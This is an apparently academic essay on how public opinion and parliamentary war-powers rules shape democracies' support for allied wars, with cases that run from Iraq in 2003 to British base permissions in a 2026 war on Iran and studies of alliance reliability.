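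*C* is also only a forecast, and politicians who get it wrong can keep their country out of an allied operation that the public would have accepted. American foreign-policy elites consistently underestimate how much the public supports engagement abroad. In 1992 officials in the first Bush administration decided against sending peacekeepers to Bosnia because they feared public opposition, although polls showed fairly high support.

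Opinion can also influence *V*, because voters choose who governs. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, distinguish "responsiveness", in which leaders adjust to what the public wants, from "selection", in which the public elects leaders who already want it. A prime minister elected for opposing wars may sincerely refuse an ally. Voters caused that refusal through their choice of leader, although it is not an anticipated refusal.

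### Schröder and Aznar

In the summer of 2002 Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats were behind in the polls, with an election due on 22 September. On 5 August he opened his campaign by saying that Germany was not available for "adventures" in Iraq, and he later ruled out taking part even with UN approval. A Pew survey that autumn found 71 per cent of Germans against using force to remove Saddam Hussein and 26 per cent in favour. The Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats each won 38.5 per cent of the vote, and Schröder's coalition with the Greens kept a narrow majority. He had also won praise for his handling of the floods that hit eastern Germany in August, so it is difficult to say how much Iraq helped him, though either issue could have made the difference in an election this close.

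The timing suggests that Schröder was thinking of votes. Less than a year earlier he had risked his government to support the American campaign after 11 September, so he did not oppose all military action. But he kept to his position on Iraq after the election, when the next one was up to four years away, and even though his party lost badly in two state elections in February 2003. That looks more like conviction, but the election campaign had also made it much harder for him to change his mind, because he would have had to break his best-known promise and the Greens would probably have left the government. The most likely explanation is that Schröder had real doubts about the war and the election gave him a reason to announce them early and without conditions.

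José María Aznar, the Spanish prime minister, faced a more hostile public and made the opposite choice. In February 2003 Spain's state polling institute found that about 91 per cent of people opposed military intervention in Iraq. On 16 March Aznar met George W. Bush and Tony Blair in the Azores, where they allowed one more day for diplomacy. Pew surveyed several European countries that month, so public opinion in those countries can be compared with what each government did.

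| Country, March 2003 | Against military action | In favour | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 81% | 13% | Backed the war and sent a non-combat force |
| France | 75% | 20% | Stayed out |
| Poland | 73% | 21% | Sent a small force, including special forces |
| Germany | 69% | 27% | Stayed out |
| Britain | 51% | 39% | Sent a large combat force |

If opinion alone had decided, Germany would have been more likely to join than Spain or Poland.

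Aznar was well protected from his voters. His People's Party held 183 of the 350 seats in Congress, so no coalition partner could walk out. The party controlled its candidate lists, and its deputies stayed loyal. The law that now requires Congress to authorise missions abroad was not passed until 2005. Aznar had also promised not to seek a third term. Most of what could have made *C* large in the model was missing, and he seems to have highly valued a closer relationship with Washington.

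He may also have hoped that firmness would earn some respect. Friedman (2022) argues in *Issue Image Tradeoffs* that leaders sometimes choose unpopular foreign policies because these convey personal traits that voters like, so the popular policy is not always the one that wins votes. His evidence comes from a survey experiment, archives and three decades of American presidential elections, so it may not apply to a Spanish prime minister who was about to retire.

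Public opinion probably limited Spain's contribution to the Iraq war. Aznar sent about 900 people on a support mission with a hospital ship, but no combat troops for the invasion. His party did reasonably well in local elections in May 2003. It lost the general election of March 2004, three days after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people, and the new government withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. The bombing makes it very hard to know how much support the party would have lost over the war alone.

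### Experiments on legislators

An experiment can test how public opinion affects what politicians say they would do, by giving them the same hypothetical crisis and varying only the public's view of it. This is useful because historical cases cannot show what a leader would have done if the public had felt differently.

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo tested the effect of public opinion on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. According to the *Supplementary Information* to their article, they found contact details for 288 current and former members, and 87 answered. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists come through a tunnel from Lebanon to seize hostages. Some of the terrorists escape back across the border, and the government considers attacking their bases with special forces and aircraft. The security establishment is divided. In half of the questionnaires, the public strongly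 supported an attack, with more than 75 per cent of voters in favour, demonstrations in the streets and letters to representatives; in the other half, the public opposed it just as strongly.

Members were more willing to attack when the public was in favour. They also expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage. They answered questions about how likely such a government was to drop in the polls, struggle to pass other policies, lose seats or fall.

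Each group had about 43 people, so the share supporting an attack would have to differ by roughly 20 points between groups before chance became an unlikely explanation. Samples this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

About three-quarters of the respondents had left the Knesset, and 43 per cent of the whole sample had been ministers or deputy ministers. People who no longer face voters have less reason to fear them. The respondents may have imagined themselves back in office, or they may think that a democracy should not fight without public support. If the second explanation is right, public opinion can restrain politicians even when they are not afraid of losing their jobs.

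The scenario also made public opinion more likely to have an effect, because the experts disagreed, both sides had reasonable arguments, and nobody had promised anything to an ally. Aznar, by contrast, had strong views about Iraq before he saw any polling.

The American political scientists tested selection separately, on ordinary voters. In 2016, Israelis compared four pairs of imaginary parties whose policies and leaders varied at random, rating each party from 0 to 10 and saying which they would vote for. Americans did much the same with imaginary candidates in two surveys in 2017. In both countries, security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Voters might therefore plausibly choose a government partly for its attitude to war, though they have less opportunity to do so when the campaign is about hospitals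 or taxes.

In an experiment on British MPs, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia also found that information about public opinion changed what the politicians wanted (*Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?*, 2022). This matters because British MPs are much closer to the people who decide whether to join an American operation than retired Israeli MPs are.

Later work on nuclear weapons is more mixed. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. High public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none, but had less effect on their willingness to retaliate for a nuclear attack. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), favourable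 public opinion also made nuclear threats by third parties seem more credible. Politicians seem to listen to the public more in some crises than in others, and perhaps least when they think their country's security leaves them little choice.

### What an alliance does to opinion

A treaty can change public opinion about defending another country. Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, found that an alliance greatly increased Americans' willingness to defend a country under attack. People worried about their country's reputation if it did nothing, and they felt a moral duty to be fair and loyal. The alliance made the most difference when the war would be costly, the stakes were low and the victim was not a democracy, which is when voters would otherwise be most inclined to stay out.

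*How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) repeated the test on more than 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about a Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, and the researchers randomly chose whether to describe the victim as a NATO member. On average, 45 per cent would use force to defend the country if it was described as outside NATO, and 74 per cent if it was described as a member. Membership raised support by 23 to 35 percentage points in every country surveyed.

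The effect of NATO membership depended on which country was attacked. Only 36 to 38 per cent of respondents would defend Bosnia or Georgia if they were outside NATO, and membership added 32 or 33 points. More than half would defend Finland or Sweden even without a treaty, so membership added less. Tomz, Weeks and Bansak conclude that an alliance can change opinion most where its promise is least reliable. A treaty with Georgia would persuade many people to defend it, but fewer would be willing to defend Georgia than Finland. The effect was also larger among people who thought their own country's NATO membership was a good thing. A president who disparages the alliance for years may therefore find allied voters less willing to help when he needs them.

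Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* summarises a study by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf that included countries outside NATO. The researchers described an unnamed, imaginary victim country and varied whether it was an ally, whether it was a democracy, how much was at stake and how costly the intervention would be. Alliance affected support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil.

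All three studies surveyed people about defending a victim of aggression. Supporting an ally that starts a war, or joins one far from home, is a different commitment. Large majorities of voters in Turkey, Germany and Spain, all American allies, opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The experiments are good evidence that Poles or Estonians could count on public sympathy if Russia attacked them, but they give much less reason to expect sympathy for an American attack on Iran.

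### Why unpopularity did not end the Afghan mission

By the late 2000s the war in Afghanistan was unpopular in much of Europe and in Canada, but nearly all the allies stayed until 2013 or 2014. The American political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in 2010 that a consensus among political elites held the coalition together despite public opinion. As Saideman (2015) summarises her argument, the main parties in each country shared an interest in supporting NATO and were jointly responsible for the mission, so none could make it a campaign issue.

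This explains how *C* can stay low while most voters oppose a war. Voters can punish the government only by voting for another party, which achieves little if that party sent the troops in the first place. People therefore tell pollsters they oppose the war without changing their vote.

Canada fits this account well. From 2006 to 2011, its government kept the coalition's fourth-largest combat presence in Afghanistan against the public's wishes. Massie argues in *Public Contestation and Policy Resistance* that it could do so because the elites agreed with one another, so nobody mobilised the opposition to the war.

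Saideman studied the limits governments put on their soldiers in Afghanistan and found no correlation between public support and willingness to fight. He counted a country as more willing if it let its troops serve in the dangerous south or east and take part in offensive operations. Most countries loosened their restrictions as the war went on, even though public support was falling. France's approach changed sharply in 2007, when Nicolas Sarkozy, who favoured NATO, replaced Jacques Chirac as president. Saideman thinks institutions determine how much public opinion matters. Coalition governments tended to impose more limits on their troops than presidents or single-party cabinets.

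The Canadian political scientist Roland Paris disagreed. He measured willingness by deaths relative to population and by troops as a share of each country's armed forces, and found that most countries with higher public support did contribute more. Saideman replied that this pattern depended on treating 40 per cent support as "high", and that moving the line five points either way would change the result. He added that any contribution looks large as a share of small armed forces, and that Germany and Italy each led the mission in a quarter of Afghanistan despite weak support at home. Saideman's argument is more convincing, mainly because changes in opinion and restrictions over time do not fit the claim that opinion was the main constraint.

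The consensus broke in the Netherlands. Dimitriu and de Graaf coded Dutch newspaper reports from July 2006 to January 2009 by whether they repeated the government's case for the mission or the rival story that it was a combat mission disguised as reconstruction, then compared the balance with monthly polls. The rival story dominated throughout, and public support for the mission fell as that story became more dominant. Deaths of Dutch soldiers did not reduce support and seemed to raise it briefly.

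Newspapers may print more criticism when their readers have already turned against a war, so the correlation does not prove that the stories caused the decline. But the sequence is consistent with Kreps's argument. The governing parties disagreed in public, which gave critics a voice inside the cabinet. Dimitriu and de Graaf find that the loss of support then directly influenced the government's decision, an effect they do not see in Denmark or Germany. They attribute this partly to the Dutch prime minister having little power over ministers from other parties.

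### Germany and Spain in March 2026

In mid-March 2026 President Trump asked other countries to send ships to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On 16 March the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, replied, "This is not our war, we have not started it." Two days later Friedrich Merz told the Bundestag that Germany would not help secure the strait militarily while the war continued. Arab News' *‘Not our war’* (2026) reports the refusals along with polls from several countries. In Germany, 58 per cent opposed the war and 25 per cent supported it; in Spain, 68 per cent opposed it.

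Merz's case looks at first like anticipated refusal. He shared the aim of stopping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and in early March he said at the White House that he and Trump were "on the same page", as Matthijs recounts. He also let American forces use the Ramstein air base, according to Vohra (2026), in *Where does Europe stand on the US-Israel war with Iran?* Since he supported the goal and allowed help that needed no vote, he could well have refused the help that did need one because he was worried about voters and parliament.

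The German chancellor's own explanation for staying out of the war was that Washington had no convincing plan, had not consulted Germany and had not said that it needed European help. He would have advised against the war as the Americans were fighting it. Once there was a ceasefire, his government prepared ships for a mission in the strait, which supports his explanation because it fits with the fighting having been the main obstacle. Voters might also have found a post-war mission easier to accept, so this doesn't rule out fear of public opinion. But a chancellor can want Iran disarmed and still think that joining this war is a bad way to do it, which would make *V* negative even before he considered public opinion.

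Pedro Sánchez had even less reason to fear his voters when he refused the use of Spain's bases and defied Trump's threat to cut off trade, because he agreed with them about the war. Cornelius Adebahr of the German Council on Foreign Relations told Vohra that this was an easy position for the leader of a Socialist party critical of Israel's wars, in a country where only about 15 per cent of people view Trump favourably. Public support probably made it easier for Sánchez to withstand Trump's threats. It may also have made him more outspoken, since a public quarrel with Trump was unlikely to lose him many votes.

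The Spanish polls of 2003 and 2026 came from different organisations and asked different questions, but the Iraq war clearly faced more opposition than the war on Iran. Spain nevertheless backed the Iraq war and refused its bases for the war on Iran. The biggest difference was who governed. In 2003 it was a conservative who wanted to be close to Bush, and in 2026 it was Sánchez, a Socialist who had little in common with Trump. Spanish voters may have affected the decision mainly by choosing their government, although few of them can have chosen Sánchez with a war on Iran in mind.

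Most of western Europe doubted that the war was legal. In RUSI's *Trump lashes out at Europe* (2026), the researcher Kamil Zwolski explains that the UN had not approved it and that there was no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack to justify it as self-defence. The allies had not agreed to it in NATO either. This had legal weight in Germany, where the constitution restricts operations outside a collective security system. But neither the law nor the lack of consultation can explain why the two governments treated their bases differently, since the legal case for the war was no stronger in Germany and Washington had consulted neither government.

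Fear of retaliation mattered most to countries with forces near Iran. Iran had attacked a French base in the United Arab Emirates as well as the British bases. Antonio Giustozzi, another RUSI researcher, told Vohra that Britain and France feared a greater threat if they became involved. France let American aircraft land at some of its bases only after Washington guaranteed that the aircraft would not take part in attacks on Iran. This seems a reasonable precaution against retaliation, although it would also have reassured French voters and lawyers. Spain is much farther from Iran, so Trump's threat to trade was probably the more immediate danger, and it gave Spain a reason to help.

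The clearest sign that public opinion swayed politicians came from opposition parties in Britain, where YouGov found 49 per cent against the attacks and 28 per cent in favour. The Conservatives and Nigel Farage's Reform UK at first supported the American and Israeli strikes, but toned down that support as the war proved unpopular. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, even defended Keir Starmer against Trump's insults. Both parties had stated a view before they adjusted it, and that kind of evidence is missing for Merz and Sánchez. The shift also helped Starmer, who no longer had to fear that a rival would win votes by accusing him of abandoning an ally.

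## How governments help an ally without a vote

A parliament's veto covers only the acts that its war-powers rule names. The German Act requires a vote before armed German soldiers go into action abroad, but not before an American aircraft takes off from Germany or a German spy works in a foreign capital. The British convention applies to sending British forces into combat. A government that wants to help an ally but expects to lose a vote, or would rather not hold one, can offer help that the rule doesn't cover.

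Allies share intelligence and airfields every day in peacetime, and no parliament could vote on each exchange, so a government that offers this help is not always trying to avoid parliament. In a war, though, the help can be worth more than a squadron of aircraft.

### British bases and the war on Iran

In February 2026, before the war on Iran began, Keir Starmer refused to let the United States launch its first strikes from two British bases, RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. American bombers had flown from Missouri to Iran's nuclear sites and back in June 2025, but that raid lasted one night. TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers' Role* explains that a longer campaign is much easier if crews can rearm and maintain their bombers closer to the target.

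The war started on 28 February without British help. On 1 March Starmer accepted a second, narrower American request to use the bases against the Iranian missiles that were hitting Gulf states. The next day he told MPs that he had refused to join the offensive but had separately agreed to help defend allies and an estimated 300,000 British citizens in the region. The record of his statement, Parallel Parliament's *Middle East Debate* (2026), also gives his military reason, which was that the RAF could not shoot down every missile in flight, while the Americans could destroy them before launch. MPs questioned him but did not vote.

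In its legal summary of 1 March, the UK Government (2026) avoided the question of whether the American and Israeli attack was lawful. It argued that Iran had unlawfully attacked countries that had taken no part in the hostilities, and that some of them had asked for help. Britain could therefore use force to defend them, or support an ally that did, if nothing else would stop the attacks and the force was necessary and proportionate. On this reasoning, American bombers could use British bases only to strike missile facilities involved in the attacks on those countries.

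Chatham House doubted that anyone could apply this limit in practice. The same Iranian launcher might fire at Bahrain one day and at Israel or an American ship the next. Taken literally, the rule would let an American crew from Fairford attack a launcher that threatened a Gulf state, but not one that threatened other Americans. Iran also could not tell which strikes from British bases were defensive. Starmer described the targets more loosely than his lawyers had. In a letter to the attorney general, Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted him as including "the infrastructure that sits behind" the launchers.

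The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* raises a stricter legal objection. It accepts that Britain may shoot down missiles aimed at its allies, but not that Britain may support attacks on the facilities that launched them. This seems too strict, because a country under repeated missile fire can hardly defend itself for long if it cannot attack the launchers. Chatham House's practical criticism is harder to answer.

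British aircraft did not attack the launchers themselves. In a question reproduced on his website as *DEFENCE* (Lewis, 2026), the Conservative MP Sir Julian Lewis could not see why the Americans could retaliate for an attack on a British base but the RAF could not. The legal argument would have allowed both to do so. But British bombing would have made it much harder to say that Britain was staying out of the war, and would have given MPs a stronger case for a vote.

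*The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that eighteen American bombers arrived at Fairford between 6 and 13 March and flew their first missions on 10 March. In RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), the airpower researcher Christoph Bergs expected the limit to defensive operations to keep the number of flights modest.

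On 20 March ministers widened the permission to include Iranian missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's foreign minister replied that Starmer was endangering British lives, according to Arab News' *UK approves US use of British bases to strike Iran missile sites* (2026). Ministers again relied on the collective self-defence of the region. Orakhelashvili points out in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (2026) that the Gulf states must first decide whether they need defending, and that Britain had told the UN that at least three of them had asked for help. But an attack on a merchant ship is not obviously an attack on a Gulf state. Drone Wars UK noted later in March that the government had published no legal case for the wider permission.

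It is also unclear whether Britain could enforce its limits. Drone Wars UK describes a purely American chain of command, in which a bomber might receive its target only after take-off, as happened in 2003. British officers in a joint headquarters can hold a "red card" that stops British aircraft from joining an attack, but they probably could not stop an American attack. In May an MP asked whether the defence secretary reviews individual targets before approving American missions. The minister replied in general terms that Britain considers the legal basis and policy reasons for any support (Parallel Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

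The limit did rule out some attacks. When President Trump threatened Iran's bridges and power plants in April, Britain was ready to refuse to let the US use its bases for such attacks, according to a newspaper report cited in TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure*.

American strikes resumed in July, just as Britain was changing its prime minister. South China Morning Post's *UK's Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026) reported that officials were again worried about civilian targets. On Friday 17 July, Starmer met senior ministers and officials, and they decided to keep the existing policy. Andy Burnham, who took office the following Monday, agreed. Al Arabiya English's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026) attributed this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Britain thus renewed its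 part in the war without a vote, and The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* noted that Burnham's office had not yet made an official statement.

Later that week a bomber from Fairford attacked Iran, and Iran's foreign ministry called Britain an "accomplice", according to Morning Star's *Burnham urged to do the 'right thing'* (2026). The United States flew all its bombers home from the base in early October, after the discovery of a planned terrorist attack there. The headline of Fortune's *Air Force removes all bombers from British base* (2026) links the plot to Iran.

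### The bills to give MPs a vote on bases

Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader who now sits as an independent, presented his bill on 4 March, three days after Starmer first gave permission. The bill required a vote before ministers lent a base for armed conflict, but allowed for exemptions and for approval afterwards in some circumstances. Eleven MPs supported it, including Diane Abbott, John McDonnell and the Green MP Ellie Chowns.

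Corbyn's bill had almost no chance of passing. Any MP can present a bill this way, but it gets no guaranteed time for debate, so a single objection is usually enough to stop it. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th March 2026* (2026) lists 17 April as the date for the bill's second reading, which is the first real debate on a bill. The bill's page, Parallel Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill 2024-26* (2026), shows nothing after the formal first reading. The bill lapsed when the session ended on 29 April, because bills of this kind do not carry over into the next session.

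According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* (2026), Chowns's bill from the same session would have required ministers to publish their reasons, a legal assessment and an objective before asking the Commons to approve a deployment. It would have applied equivalent rules to foreign forces using British bases. Another bill that session, from the Liberal Democrat Calum Miller, would have had Parliament's intelligence committee oversee American operations from Britain, which would have given MPs information but no veto.

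Starmer had proposed a law in 2020 to require the Commons' consent for military action. Chowns reminded the defence secretary, John Healey, of this on 16 March. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records that Healey said he was happy to look at her bill but did not promise to support it. A week later the Liberal Democrats demanded a vote on the terms of the American agreement. Asked a similar question, ministers said they consider each request for a base case by case.

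The government may have been reluctant because a debate would have exposed Labour's divisions, and a vote on bases would have set a precedent that later governments might have struggled to ignore. Fear of defeat is not a convincing explanation, since Labour had a large majority and the Conservatives, who at first wanted Britain to do more, would have found it awkward to vote against doing less.

### Ramstein and the German courts

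Gerhard Schröder kept German troops out of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but he let American aircraft use German bases and airspace, and thousands of German soldiers guarded American barracks. The guards were in Germany, so the government did not need a parliamentary vote to deploy them. In a 2005 case about a major who had refused orders, the Federal Administrative Court expressed serious legal doubts about this kind of help too.

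American forces are in Germany under treaties that the Bundestag approved decades ago, which leave the government to decide how far to question what its ally does there. American pilots in the United States steer armed drones over the Middle East through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, because the curvature of the Earth rules out a direct radio link. In August 2012 a drone strike on a Yemeni village killed a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda and a policeman who was with him. In the largest legal test of the arrangement with Germany, their relatives sued the German government to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein for such strikes.

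The relatives partly won in 2019, when the higher administrative court in Münster ordered the government to check whether American strikes in Yemen that used Ramstein complied with international law, and to press Washington if they did not. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that judgment in 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court also rejected the relatives' complaint on 15 July 2025.

The Constitutional Court accepted that Germany has a general responsibility to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even for foreigners abroad. This becomes a duty to protect a particular person only if the danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating international law. The case failed on the second condition. The judges gave the government considerable freedom to make its own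 assessments in foreign policy, and thought the American view of who counts as a lawful target was at least defensible.

The judgment gives parliament no new role, but a court could still restrict an ally's use of a German base in narrow circumstances, if someone endangered by the ally's attacks brings a claim. The claimant would need evidence of a pattern of unlawful killing, and the United States would hold most of it. This case took more than a decade, which matters more to an ally planning a short campaign.

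Other European governments lent bases in 2026 while staying out of the fighting. GZERO Media's *Europe holds Iran position* lists France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Portugal, alongside Britain, as countries whose bases American bombers had reportedly used in some way. An American general called most European allies "extremely supportive", though their public statements gave a different impression.

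### Intelligence, tankers and borrowed soldiers

Intelligence is the easiest help to give without a parliamentary vote, because it is secret and civilians often collect it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two agents of Germany's foreign intelligence service stayed in Baghdad and sent reports that reached the Americans. The German government said their main purpose was to protect places such as hospitals and embassies from bombing. Retired American generals later described the information as militarily valuable. A parliamentary inquiry began examining the affair in 2006, three years too late to stop the intelligence sharing.

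Refuelling an ally's aircraft in flight is closer to combat, and countries differ on whether it needs a vote. When Germany joined the coalition against Islamic State in 2015, the Bundestag's mandate covered tanker and reconnaissance aircraft, although neither would drop bombs. The United States has read its own law more narrowly. That law requires the president to obtain authorisation after 60 days of "hostilities". In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American forces were providing nearly 70 per cent of the intelligence and most of the tankers for the air war in Libya. It argued that this mostly supporting role did not amount to hostilities, even though American drones were also firing missiles.

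The same argument came up over Yemen, where American tankers refuelled Saudi-led aircraft until late 2018. In 2019 both houses of Congress passed a resolution that expressly counted refuelling as hostilities, but President Trump vetoed it. A legislature that wants to control this kind of help may have to say so in advance, because the executive will otherwise interpret the law's wording in its own favour.

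Military personnel on exchange with an ally's forces raise a similar problem. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, told MPs in 2016 that the British convention does not apply to them, because they operate under the host nation's command. This exemption covered the British pilots who had bombed Syria with the Americans before the Commons approved strikes there. The distinction is clear in law, but most voters would have assumed that British pilots were not bombing Syria before the vote.

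German law gives the government less freedom to help an ally without a vote. The 2008 judgment on the AWACS flights made clear that deploying Germans in a mixed NATO crew can also require the Bundestag's consent. The British approach gives an ally more certainty of help, at least until the public learns of it.

### Special forces

British governments do not comment on special forces, so MPs cannot easily ask for a vote on deploying them. The war powers resolution that Gordon Brown's government drafted in 2008 exempted them. Ministers have good reason to keep a raid secret beforehand, but the exemption also covers missions that last for months.

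In Germany, the Bundestag votes on sending special forces abroad, but the government keeps the details of their operations secret. The November 2001 mandate for the campaign against al-Qaeda included about 100 special forces soldiers, and the Bundestag debated it in public. The government then briefed only a few senior MPs, in confidence, on what those soldiers did. An Italian law from 2015 lets the prime minister use special forces in a crisis abroad without a parliamentary vote, under the rules for intelligence operations. The prime minister informs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

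The German method shows that a government can keep secrets about a mission and still get parliament's consent. It works less well when the mission's existence is secret, since a public motion would reveal it.

### Does a cyberattack need a mandate?

Cyber operations are a difficult case under the German Act, which applies to "armed" forces "abroad". A soldier can break into a foreign network from an office in Germany without touching a weapon, so the Act, read literally, might never apply to such operations.

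The German government has told the Bundestag since at least 2015 that military cyber operations are subject to the same constitutional conditions as any other use of the armed forces, including parliament's consent where the Act requires it. Most German legal scholars who discuss the question judge an operation by its effects. If malware destroys a power station or disables air defences as a missile would, they consider the soldiers who send it to be taking part in an armed operation, wherever they are. The 2008 judgment supports this reading because it applied the rule to unarmed aircraft.

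The disagreement is mainly about cyber operations that do no damage. Copying files from a foreign server looks like espionage, which needs no mandate, but the same access may later let an ally attack. According to German press reports, a Bundeswehr unit broke into an Afghan mobile phone company's network in 2015 to get information about a kidnapped German aid worker. MPs had approved a mission to train and advise Afghan forces, but had not approved hacking an Afghan company. If the unit only read data, the government could argue that it didn't need parliament's separate consent, but that argument would have been much weaker if the soldiers had shut the network down.

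A vote could also ruin the operation, because a public motion naming the target would give its owner time to fix the weakness. The government might rely on the exception for imminent danger, but that would be hard to defend for a cyberattack that took months to prepare. A general mandate for a wider operation, with cyber tools among the listed capabilities, would be safer. The government could also use the civilian intelligence service, because the Act applies only to soldiers, although intelligence laws would still limit what the service could do.

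The United States relies on notifying Congress about cyber operations. In a 2011 report to Congress, the Pentagon said that a cyber operation might not send any personnel into an area of hostilities, which would trigger the War Powers Resolution, although it could be part of a larger campaign that did. A later law requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. Britain's Parliament has never voted on a cyber operation. In 2018 the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, revealed that Britain had conducted a major cyber campaign against Islamic State. MPs had approved air strikes on the group, which arguably implied their consent to the cyber campaign, but the government had not asked them to approve it.

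An ally can expect cyber help from Britain or the United States without a vote, and from Germany if the operation stays close to espionage. The ally would be unwise to count on German soldiers to disable another country's infrastructure unless the Bundestag has already approved the wider operation.

### What the ally gets

The case for these practices is that they make allies more dependable, because a promise that needs no vote depends only on the government. Starmer gave permission a day after the war began, and it remained in force through a ceasefire and a change of prime minister. Germany let American forces use its bases during two wars that its chancellors declined to join.

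Critics reply that governments are making parliamentary consent meaningless. Wars increasingly depend on drones, special forces and cyber operations, so a rule written for large troop deployments covers a shrinking share of how states fight. These critics consider the strikes that May ordered in 2018 and Sunak in 2024 less important than help that never looks like a British operation. The ally, meanwhile, gets only limited help. Britain refused to help with the first strikes, which the United States wanted most, then lent its bases for attacks on a list of targets and kept that decision under review.

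These two complaints partly conflict. If Britain cannot check what the bombers hit, its limits barely restrict the United States and MPs have a serious grievance. If it can, the help is narrow, but ministers are exercising some of the control that MPs want. The available evidence suggests that both are partly true. Officials seem to have been ready to refuse attacks on power plants, which anyone could identify afterwards, but they have never explained how they would recognise a missile depot that fell outside the limits.

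Base permissions also create a risk of entrapment that a single vote might have exposed. In three weeks, Britain went from refusing the use of its bases to allowing it against missile sites and then to defend shipping, and each step was small enough to present as a continuation of the last. British territory became a target in a war that Parliament never approved when Iran fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, shortly before Britain widened its permission in March. One missile failed and the other appears to have been intercepted.

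If one of those missiles had killed people, the prime minister would have had to defend the policy without being able to say that the opposition had voted for it. Help without a vote is quick to obtain but could therefore be easier to lose in a long and damaging war. The British permission lasted at least from March into the summer of 2026, although the ceasefire made it easier to maintain for much of that time.

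## How reliably democracies join, stay and leave

An ally planning a war needs to know how often democracies keep their military promises. The Turkish and British refusals show that a government can lose a vote, but not how often this happens, and people remember refusals better than kept promises. Political scientists have therefore counted broken treaties, troop deployments and early withdrawals across dozens of countries. Their results conflict in places, partly because a state that is slow to join a war may be dependable once it has joined.

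### Two theories of democratic promises

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a legislature makes a government's promises easier to believe. A government that consults legislators early finds out what they will accept, so it makes fewer promises that it cannot keep. Legislators who have publicly voted for a commitment also look foolish if they abandon it. Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that foreign governments can follow a democracy's debates and read its newspapers, so they will usually notice when it is losing interest in a commitment.

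Alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances, and many scholars took this as evidence of reliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) disagreed in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, arguing that an alliance can last for decades simply because nobody attacks its members. They also argued that democratic majorities shift, so the majority that has to keep a promise may want different things from the one that made it. In their tests, democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid.

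A majority can be unstable even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three parties of equal size must choose between fighting beside an ally, sending it supplies and staying out:

- Party A prefers fighting, then supplies, then staying out.
- Party B prefers supplies, then staying out, then fighting.
- Party C prefers staying out, then fighting, and thinks half measures are worst.

In a parliament of three parties, A and C prefer fighting to sending supplies, A and B prefer sending supplies to staying out, and B and C prefer staying out to fighting. Whatever the parliament decides, two of the three parties would prefer another option, and the result depends on the order of the votes. Party discipline and coalition agreements usually hide this problem until a coalition breaks up.

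Martin's argument applies best to promises that legislators have approved. A prime minister who makes a promise at a summit and consults parliament months later gets little of the benefit.

### Counting broken treaties

Older studies suggested that allies joined a partner's war only about 25 per cent of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell pointed out that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so an ally that stays out of other wars has not broken its treaty. Suppose twelve states each have an ally at war, their treaties cover only four of these wars, and three of those four states join. The older method gives a rate of 25 per cent (three of twelve), while counting only the wars covered by the treaties gives 75 per cent (three of four).

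In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds then used detailed data on treaties from 1816 to 1944 to study who breaks them. She found that states kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. She reasoned that alliances are burdensome, so leaders mostly sign the ones they expect to honour. She therefore expected violations to come from states that lose little by breaking their word, or from changes since the treaty was signed. As she expected, non-democracies and major powers broke treaties more often than other states, and so did states whose power or way of making policy had changed.

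This is good evidence for Martin and Lipson, but the data end before NATO existed and before any of today's main war-powers laws, and there were few democracies for much of the period. The wars are also not a random sample, because an aggressor has good reason not to attack a country whose ally it expects to fight. Wars therefore probably test weak promises more often than strong ones, and the average alliance may have been more reliable than the 75 per cent figure suggests.

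Leeds reaches the opposite conclusion about democracies from Gartzke and Gleditsch, and the difference may again come partly from how they define failure. The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so the finding about major powers may matter as much to its allies as the one about democracies.

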